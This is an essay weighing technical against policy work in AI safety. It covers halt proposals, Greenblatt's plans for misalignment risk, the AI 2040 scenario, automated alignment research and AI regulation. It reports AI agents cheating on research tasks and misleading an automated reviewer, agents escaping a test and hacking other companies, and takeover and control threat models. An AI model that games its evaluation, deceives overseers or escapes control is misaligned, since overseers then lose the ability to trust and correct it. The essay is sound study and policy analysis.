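|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project racing for superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements and aren't based on probabilities. The top row also seems to describe a successful halt. The table lists the difficulty of achieving one among the scenario's drawbacks but doesn't include it in the risk ratings, so it is better evidence of what MIRI fears than of what a government should expect if it attempts a halt and only partly succeeds.

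In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a level that many near-frontier models of 2025 already slightly exceeded. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years, so the halt has to be global.

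Scher and colleagues also try to persuade readers who find the first premise extreme. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They argue that even a 10 percent risk is far more than any other industry is allowed to impose on the public. That is a good argument for caution, but it supports a weaker conclusion than MIRI's. Anyone who puts the danger at 10 percent presumably thinks that today's methods, or modest improvements on them, have a fair chance of being good enough. Such a person has reason to doubt the second premise, and more alignment research might lower the 10 percent risk.

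The reply that I'd expect to trouble a committed advocate is a different one: even a halt needs a way to end.

MIRI accepts this and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It proposes lifting the Halt once there is "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophe, which may take decades of research. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Work to build such a field would have to begin years before the treaty comes up for review. In the earlier model of discovery, a halt that extends the available time from 5 years to 50 makes an extra researcher almost ten times as useful when the problem is very hard.

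The halt's limits on computing would also weaken if algorithms kept improving while the researchers worked. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the treaty neither monitors nor restricts training runs below 10^22. They would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, although they say that banning research is normally a bad idea. If some of this research continued despite the ban, there would be less time for alignment work, and early progress on it would matter more.

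Yudkowsky and Soares can answer part of this reply. They think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should first use the halt to enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers. The enhanced people would then solve alignment. On that plan, today's alignment researchers contribute little with or without a halt. But enhancing human intelligence is also an unsolved technical problem, and the halt would have to last until somebody solved it.

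Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change of course in a footnote to the announcement. She argued that the institute should keep a substantial focus on research but shift it towards technical work that supports regulation, such as safety standards and the metrics behind them. One reader commented that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that so few attempts are weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. The reader added that conceptual breakthroughs in physics often came suddenly. Another reader, replying to MIRI's announcement on a different forum, predicted that the institute would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

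The second premise divides the two sides. Someone answering for MIRI in the comments said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not believe that alignment will come too late.

### Safety lies outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nearly everything in MIRI's argument but also doubt that making models safer is the best use of effort. In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they consider a model asked to write a marketing email. The same text could serve an honest business or a fraudster who adds a malicious link. The request doesn't contain the information that makes the email dangerous, so the model can't distinguish the two cases.

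They argue from three premises: whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, for what and against which defences; a model usually sees too little of this to decide well; and determined attackers will eventually get hold of a capable model without safeguards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the attack lands, in email filters, browsers, software patches or the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, because these work whichever model the attacker used.

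*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes this part of a wider view that AI, like electricity or the internet, changes society over decades, as fast as institutions absorb it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from shocks. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because such a system would be brittle if a model escaped it. So the policy that replaces technical work here is close to the opposite of MIRI's.

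The argument is convincing for phishing but less so for systems that act on their own. An AI agent with access to a computer picks its own intermediate steps, and the harm may come from a step that no user asked for. There is then no fraudster whose intentions matter, and much of the danger comes from what the model tends to do. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes agents at Arcadia Impact that were told to raise the score on a research task. The context was harmless and nobody had asked them to cheat, but they sometimes did so brazenly, and the staff found it hard to predict when.

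Narayanan and Kapoor argue that operators can restrict an agent's permissions, monitor it and audit its work, all from outside the model. This is reasonable, but it affects which technical work is worth doing more than whether any is worth doing. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of monitoring an agent can evade. Knowing how often an agent disobeys also helps operators decide how much access to give it, so the model's tendencies are relevant even when every defence is outside the model.

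Scher and colleagues also argue that defenders may eventually be able to harden all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack some systems before anyone has hardened them. For some threats, such as biological weapons, attack may stay cheaper than defence. If so, safeguards inside the leading models are useful even though they eventually fail, because they delay attackers while others patch systems and prepare. Their usefulness depends on how soon a comparable model without safeguards appears, and a few months would not be enough to rebuild a country's public health system.

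### Research that only careful companies adopt

The third argument is that good technical work can make things worse. It has two versions, one about the race between companies and one about public opinion.

The version about the race goes like this:

1. Companies with better AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
2. Safety measures cost time, so companies that adopt them slow down.
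3. Without regulation, careful companies adopt new measures and reckless ones don't.
4. Research without regulation therefore tends to put a reckless company in the lead.

This could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are competing, and the danger comes from whichever is ahead. Suppose also that researchers find a method that halves the risk from any model but slows down any developer that uses it.

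| Situation | Risk if the careful company leads | Risk if the reckless company leads | Chance that the careful company leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 4% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| New method, no rule | 2% | 10% | 20% | 8.4% |
| New method, rule binds both | 2% | 5% | 50% | 3.5% |

Without a rule, the discovery raises the risk by 1.4 percentage points, even though it works perfectly and nobody misuses it, whereas with a rule requiring its use it lowers the risk by 3.5 points. A rule with no new method to require would have left the risk at 7 percent. The argument therefore supports regulation, but not the idea that regulation can replace research. It implies that research is worth more once the rule applies to everyone, so a researcher who accepts it has a reason to want both.

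Whether the first effect is this strong depends on how far the careful company falls behind. In the example, research without a rule does harm only if the careful company's chance of leading falls below 37.5 percent. The second premise is the weakest, because some safety work makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell, and a method that takes no extra time or money doesn't put a company behind. The argument is strongest against measures such as long testing periods, which delay a release without visibly benefiting the customer.

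The version about public opinion starts from the fact that AI companies depend on other people's consent. They need investors, staff and customers, and regulators could close them down after a disaster. Critics of the companies' safety teams argue that these teams improve the companies' appearance of safety much more than their actual safety. The critics think nobody can make a general-purpose system truly safe while companies scale it up this quickly. The public could help by restricting the scaling, but they say that seeing serious researchers work on safety persuades people not to. This effect differs from risk compensation, where the developer takes more risk, because it relaxes the people who might have restrained the developer.

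The argument that safety work gives false reassurance depends largely on the claim that real safety is out of reach. If a team can make AI appreciably safer, the reassurance is partly deserved. Better safety work also may not reassure people more. Outsiders can rarely tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so a company could get most of the publicity benefit from a mediocre team. A good researcher who stayed away would then make the work worse without much changing how safe the company looks. Some safety work also alarms people. A team that monitors dangerous capabilities and publishes its findings may prompt a regulator to act.

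That last point depends on whether the team can publish. If the company decides what gets published, favorable results will get out more easily than unfavorable ones. A legal duty to report test results or the use of independent evaluators would weaken the critics' case considerably. The critics do give a real reason to prefer some employers and some kinds of research over others. The researcher with two job offers might reasonably ask the company who decides whether her results are published.

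### Policy has fewer people

The simplest argument is that technical and policy work both help, each has diminishing returns, and more people do technical work, so the next person should go into policy. This argument doesn't require any view about extinction or AI races. A newer version adds that AI will soon do much of the technical work.

Head counts support this argument less than they used to. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, which includes governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were roughly 300 and 100, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to nearly half in three years. These estimates are rough because they depend on a judgment about which employees of large AI companies to count. They also don't separate out technical specialists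 who work inside government, who may be in the shortest supply.

Even if the two fields had equal numbers of people, that wouldn't imply that an extra person would be equally valuable in each. A field with 600 people could need 6,000, while one with 500 could already have too many people trying to influence the same few officials. Surveys of experts don't settle where an extra person would do more good. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite, found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks deserved higher priority, but it did not ask respondents to compare technical research with policy work.

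The claim about automation has better evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores and tried again. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

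Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents with a human idea did not change how well they did.

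An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day, though the $960 excludes the cost of the chips.

But the contest favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing their scores. Revision was especially valuable because a method had to improve every one of the three to five benchmarks to score above zero. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark was responsible and change its method. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, which probably reflects the lack of a second try as much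 as the quality of the ideas. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than those who took part.

In a further test, more relevant to frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The data, only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The comparison covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, measured by the same automated audit it was optimising against, so it doesn't show that the rest of Anthropic's alignment training was unnecessary.

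The version of the paper on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers well-characterized failures for which people had already built good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns the rest of the field, where success has to be judged by people, who judge it badly. It warns that agents could produce a convincing safety case with a mistake that nobody notices, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. The version published by UK AISI gives several reasons to expect more of these mistakes from AI than from people. Training pushes an agent's mistakes towards the ones that reviewers miss. The mistakes may not look like human mistakes, and some arguments may be too difficult for any human reviewer. Agents built from the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they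 are right.

Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

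Automation therefore lowers the value of researchers who propose and test fixes for failures that a benchmark already measures, but raises the value of those who build the benchmarks. Anthropic concluded from an earlier experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from generating and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Designing evaluations is technical work that regulators also need. Policy work may also be no safer from automation. An AI can easily draft a bill or a briefing, although it can't yet replace the trust between an official and an adviser.

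The argument from automation is hard to combine with the argument for a halt. If agents can soon do most alignment research, a remedy may arrive in time, or a short halt may be enough. Scher and colleagues recognize this threat to their position and reject the premise. They argue that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to use for it. The evidence from ten measurable failures in mostly small models is compatible with both their view and the optimistic one.

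### Governments as the wrong partner

All four arguments depend on governments, or at least public institutions, using additional influence reasonably well. Some people who take the danger from AI seriously expect governments to use it badly, and conclude that technical work must not rely on the state.

The critics argue that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. But they have strong reasons to protect organised groups at home and to stay ahead of rival states. A government that regulates AI will therefore tend to restrict harmless commercial uses while it pushes military ones forward. Advocates of regulation may also lose control of how it is used. The critics cite the American environmental movement of the 1970s, which won some of the most powerful regulations ever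 passed. Those laws now delay solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

This view wrongly treats government involvement as a single quantity. A state can leave AI companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so declining to regulate does not prevent an arms race. As long as companies do most of the basic research, slowing them would also slow military AI, whatever the government intended. Officials do sometimes act on long-term concerns. In 2024, the US Commerce Secretary chose Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, for a senior post at the government's new AI safety institute.

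Even so, a researcher choosing a five-year project can't count on a competent government. If she thinks bad regulation is likely, she has a reason to favour methods that companies would adopt voluntarily because they cost little or improve the product. Uneven adoption, described above, would also reduce the value of these methods least. Tests designed for a licensing authority are riskier because they could be very valuable if the government acts on the results but almost worthless otherwise.

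## What strategy plans ask of technical work at each level of political support

The researcher with two job offers can't know what her government will be doing in five years, but she can ask what it would need from her in several scenarios. Forecasters have written strategy plans that try to answer this. Some assume a treaty between the United States and China, while others assume support from only a few worried employees who have a little computing time at one company.

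Writing out a story about the 2030s can reveal that two parts of a proposal don't fit together, even though nobody can check the story against events. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors call this "scenario scrutiny", according to a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the same group, adds that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has played it through.

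Their own plan contains such a conflict. They wanted to slow AI research, publish it and let more countries catch up. Meanwhile, the world would keep building chips. If the slowdown collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and would go faster than if nobody had slowed down. So they added a further principle that each side must be able to destroy the chips the other has added since the deal.

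A consistent plan can still be very unlikely to succeed. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right and each has an 80 percent chance, all ten go right about 11 percent of the time. The blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes a comment from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, who first thought that the group's plan needed too many improbable events, then decided that the problem was very hard and this was the best plan available.

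### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. As political will declines, so does the lead time available for safety.

| Plan | Who supports caution | Lead time | Technical work that fits |
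|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, acting together | About 10 years | Very large safety investment during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Misalignment research, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than under C | Getting safety research out of AI models and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
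| E | Almost nobody | Practically none | Little, so the priority is to build political will |

A handoff here means letting AI systems carry on the safety work, and eventually much else, because people have some reason to trust them.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one person's judgements. According to thezvi, he ranked second among 413 entries for his AI forecasts in 2025, but one good year is weak evidence of how well he can predict an event that has never happened.

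Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, and stressed how much depends on the companies' staff and leaders, even though the 68-point gap between Plans A and E seems to favour political work. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by about 0.68 points.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance the world ends up in Plan C or D. A technical result that lowers the risk by one percentage point under both plans then lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points, nearly as much as moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A. If the result is easier to achieve than the political shift, a technical team should work on the result. Someone with good access to politicians could reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimates.

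Lead time also affects which research is worth starting. A mathematical theory of provably safe AI could take many years, so it fits Plan A and hardly any other plan. A team with a few months needs methods that work on the models it already has. Under Plan D, those methods must also run on the little compute the team has, without making the rest of the company wait. Tools for verifying an international agreement are essential to Plan A but almost useless to a small team that its employer ignores.

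All four of the better plans need people to get useful research out of an AI that nobody fully trusts. They have to monitor it for sabotage, test whether it deceives them and check what it produces. This work would be most of what a Plan D team does and the first stage of a ten-year programme. No developer would use this work under Plan E, although a convincing demonstration that a model deceives its operators might help create the missing political will.

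Some research is valuable mainly because it lets a country move to a better plan. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that an American state project develop verification technology for possible international agreements, including controls built into chips. It also recommends preparing a response to the discovery of an unacceptable risk and limiting AI-driven research, with stricter oversight as the research accelerates. A government following Plan B might not use the verification tools during its one to three years, but it would need them immediately if it discovered such a risk and wanted a deal with China.

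### A decade of research by agreement

The most detailed version of Plan A is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, according to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

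Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it assumes the US makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The scenario is therefore not evidence that the US would choose this plan. It is a better test of whether China could accept the deal and whether the deal would survive Chinese cheating.

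In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the deal follows. Each country moves its AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect, and the two jointly raise a limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AIs are roughly as capable as the best human experts. Companies still train and sell models under the limit, so the economy changes enormously, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

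In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described alignment work that assumes the AIs may be hostile. Under the plan, they run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people, and testers keep trying to break the defences. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned models to learn how well such models can hack or manipulate.

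With those defences in place, researchers use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not yet in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs then do alignment research and try to develop systems that people can understand much better or even prove safe. If they fail, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo doubts that ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve alignment in a few years. Such a workforce would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one calendar year, and an extra person would add practically nothing. Human researchers matter most before then, when they have to establish whether the AIs are honest. If the AIs aren't, all that work could produce a persuasive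 wrong answer. So even under a ten-year plan, the most valuable human research may be the kind that Plans C and D need.

The group's alignment roadmap is consistent with this. One of its authors said in the comments on *AI 2040* that they had written it for Plan C, which allows much less lead time than Plan A. He also conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy to decide what they should value may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

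### Why the pause can't last

Alexander gives three reasons for using the time quickly, the first of which is that agreements collapse. START and New START, which limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, together lasted a few decades. The war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, that chance falls to about 35 percent.

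The second reason is hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The estimate depends on when the deal begins. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one author warned that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal starts when an intelligence explosion is well under way.

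Hardware and algorithms also improve, so a model that takes an enormous data centre to train today may one day need only a university's computers. Inspectors could then no longer be sure of finding every dangerous project. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given level of AI would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A plan that lasts a decade therefore has to slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as control chips.

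Alexander adds a drawback of delay that the scenario leaves out. During a pause, the world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. He thinks this consideration alone would still allow a pause of decades, somewhat longer than the other considerations would allow.

Research findings remain usable after a deal collapses, but there may not be time to apply them. If a deal has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, a three-year project has about a 73 percent chance of finishing before the deal collapses, and a ten-year project about 35 percent. A long programme is therefore more likely to be useful if it produces usable results every few years than if it produces them only at the end.

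The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does happen. This isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 7 percent, which covers only AI takeover. Under current conditions, Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not.

On these figures, futures that follow Plan A account for at most 3 percentage points (15 percent of 20 percent) of the overall risk. If the other futures resemble current conditions, they account for at least 40 points. This supports Greenblatt's focus on the plans with less political support, though a large risk may also be hard to reduce. The small remaining risk under Plan A doesn't mean that alignment research matters little there, because the 15 percent already assumes about a decade of it. Without that research, Plan A would mostly postpone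 the danger.

### Objections to the plan

Many critics reject the plan's premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. thezvi, who takes the plan seriously, agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it, since the restrictions would then be very burdensome and prevent little.

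Others find the politics naive. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the scenario never considers that the US government might take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the law already allows it, that voters dislike the companies, and that a president who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Cheng and Katzke thought a takeover unlikely for legal and financial reasons, but they wrote before AI became a major election issue. For technical researchers, a takeover could be the worst way to get a slowdown, because it might give them more time but shut most of them out.

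Nate Soares of MIRI objects to the central technical idea. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it. He sees some chance that the attempt would frighten world leaders into a full shutdown, called Plan S in the scenario.

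If Soares is right, using more AIs as researchers would make things worse unless people can judge their work. The earlier experiments with AI agents don't settle this, because people had already built the tests. It would help to measure how often human experts notice a subtle mistake in a long alignment argument written by an AI, which researchers can do now, without a treaty.

Tom Davidson, another critic, worries that if a deal broke down, the growing stock of chips, which he calls "dry tinder", would become available for a race. The plan's answer is the principle of destroying new chips. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. One commenter doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada.

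A simpler remedy is to limit the number of chips and worry less about algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* considers this version easier to enforce and worth working out. A shutdown has the same weakness if chip production continues. In Plan S as written, chip factories keep expanding slowly under regulation, and a commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out that decades of better chips would make the eventual race much faster. The commenter suggested shrinking the factories and banning research into more efficient chips, so that anyone who left the deal would take as long as possible to catch up.

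### Whether research should be public

The plan's most disputed feature is "total research transparency." Roughly, everyone can see anything that a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and outsiders can run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' conversations remain protected.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for research transparency from the experience of METR, which evaluates frontier models. METR's staff spent months assessing the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. They had to justify each piece of information they wanted to publish, so they designed their questions around an argument they had chosen in advance. They couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers, and for months only a small group inside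 METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people saw the material, they raised many new considerations.

Transparency would raise r, the chance that an outside researcher's finding reaches the people building the systems, and would help the researcher learn what those developers need. This matters most in a long slowdown, when outsiders have time to contribute.

If companies had to publish their techniques, they would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Critics also fear that new techniques could make AI models whose weights are already public dangerously capable, and that companies would still race to be first. Nobody could take the knowledge back if the policy turned out to be a mistake.

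The plan's answer is that ideas spread to secret projects much more easily than chips do. During the slowdown, it would therefore get most improvements from larger computers and heavily restrict progress in algorithms. Boaz Barak of OpenAI doesn't agree with everything in the plan but likes its push for more openness.

The dispute over publication depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. If it needs a data centre that inspectors can find, publication helps safety researchers more than it helps a secret project. If a clever algorithm on modest hardware would be enough, one published paper could undo the slowdown. A rule that allowed publication of safety methods only could be hard to apply. Training models on people's ratings, for example, made them both more reliable and more useful, so an official would have struggled to classify it.

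The METR employee who wrote the case for transparency expects the world to settle for a weaker system that relies on outside auditors. Evaluators who work inside a company for a time could learn much more than they would from a questionnaire. But there would still be few of them, and one METR employee who did this for three weeks could not reveal anything, even to his own manager.

### Shorter delays

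Most people with influence over AI are asking for less than a decade of delay. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes considerable disagreement among them.

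Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, has called for an extra year or two, roughly the lead time in Greenblatt's Plan B. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed moving company resources from the riskiest research to safer work, which could lead to more safety research each month even if it gave researchers no extra time.

Gan's model, described earlier, allows a rough comparison. In the model, a common rule limited to a one-year delay lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, and a fivefold increase in racing labs' safety compute lowered it to about 54 percent. Shifting resources to safety could therefore reduce the risk nearly as much as a one-year delay, but either would leave it at around one half.

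Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short and even a year probably wouldn't be enough. A deceptive model's faults may not show until it's too late, so developers can't rely on fixing each failure as it appears. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run with a different design, and some safety measures will themselves take time.

People who want to slow AI development would use the time for different purposes. In July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A year spent this way would go largely to patching software and strengthening other defences outside the models. The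 lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws want companies to coordinate their pace while alignment and safety research catches up, according to a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, for both purposes (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). A government could grant the delay and still leave alignment researchers with little more money or access than before.

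It is also unclear how much time one country could gain alone. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One measure he favours would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. But if the nearest Chinese company caught up within about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, and then kept going, an American delay would be closer to Plan C than to Plan B.

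The tools the signatories want would also take time to build. Alexander reports that the technology for monitoring each other's data centres would take one or two years to develop. If governments started only after agreeing to a delay of that length, the technology would be ready at about the time the delay ended.

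## What rules ask of safety tests and what the tests can show

A legislature can order companies to test their AI models, but someone has to know how to test them. This is why some claim that policy cannot work without technical research. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) develop this claim in the most detail in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which describes three uses of technical work. It can identify where governments need to step in, for example by tracking how realistic AI-generated video is becoming. It can also assess whether a measure would work. For example, policymakers took up watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, while it was unclear whether the available methods were good enough. Finally, it can provide ways to enforce rules, such as a reliable method for auditors to test a model without seeing its internal workings.

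Reuel and colleagues sort this work into six capacities, each with problems that nobody has solved.

| Capacity | What it allows | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what AI systems can do and how they affect society | Finding the blind spots of an evaluation |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models and data | Sharing users' logs with researchers without breaching privacy |
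| Verification | Checking a developer's claims | Confirming which data a developer trained a model on |
| Security | Protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse | Building a model that resists harmful modification |
| Operationalization | Turning legal aims into technical standards and procedures | Correcting a model that is already in use |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects develop | Predicting future abilities and impacts |

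Their catalogue leaves out work that directly makes AI systems safer unless it also helps to govern them, so it excludes most alignment research. A regulator with all six capacities could show that a model is dangerous and still not know how to build a safer one. That is enough if the government is willing to refuse the model, but if it wants the model's benefits, it also needs someone who can fix the model.

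Reuel and colleagues also don't claim that solving every problem on the list would solve AI governance. Many of the difficulties are political, and some of the tools could do harm. A mechanism that reports what a chip is doing could reveal a secret training run, but it could also let a government spy on people who use their hardware lawfully.

### What the law requires now

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares European, American and Chinese policy documents with the methods then available, and identifies several demands that nobody could reliably meet. For example, European law requires developers of high-risk systems to attend to possible biases in their data, but fairness has no agreed technical definition. The main European document in the comparison, the AI Act, is still in force, but the main American one, President Biden's 2023 executive order, is not.

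The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The tests must follow standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art". Researchers can therefore change what the law demands, because a better test can become part of the duty without a new vote. But the law also requires little testing where the science is undeveloped. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues noted that no evaluation existed for a wide range of risks.

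A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter write down in advance which levels of risk they would find unacceptable. They assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They normally bring in outside evaluators, and they report to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

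Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The chance that a regulator acts on a failed test (a in the earlier illustration) is therefore no longer close to zero in Europe, at least on paper, which makes better tests more valuable.

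In the United States, developers' legal duties come mainly from the states, since federal testing is still mostly voluntary. California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours. Illinois requires annual audits under a law known as SB 315.

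One test may have to serve several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a single risk assessment process for both California's statute and the EU's. This avoids duplicate work, but a mistake in the process would reach regulators in both places.

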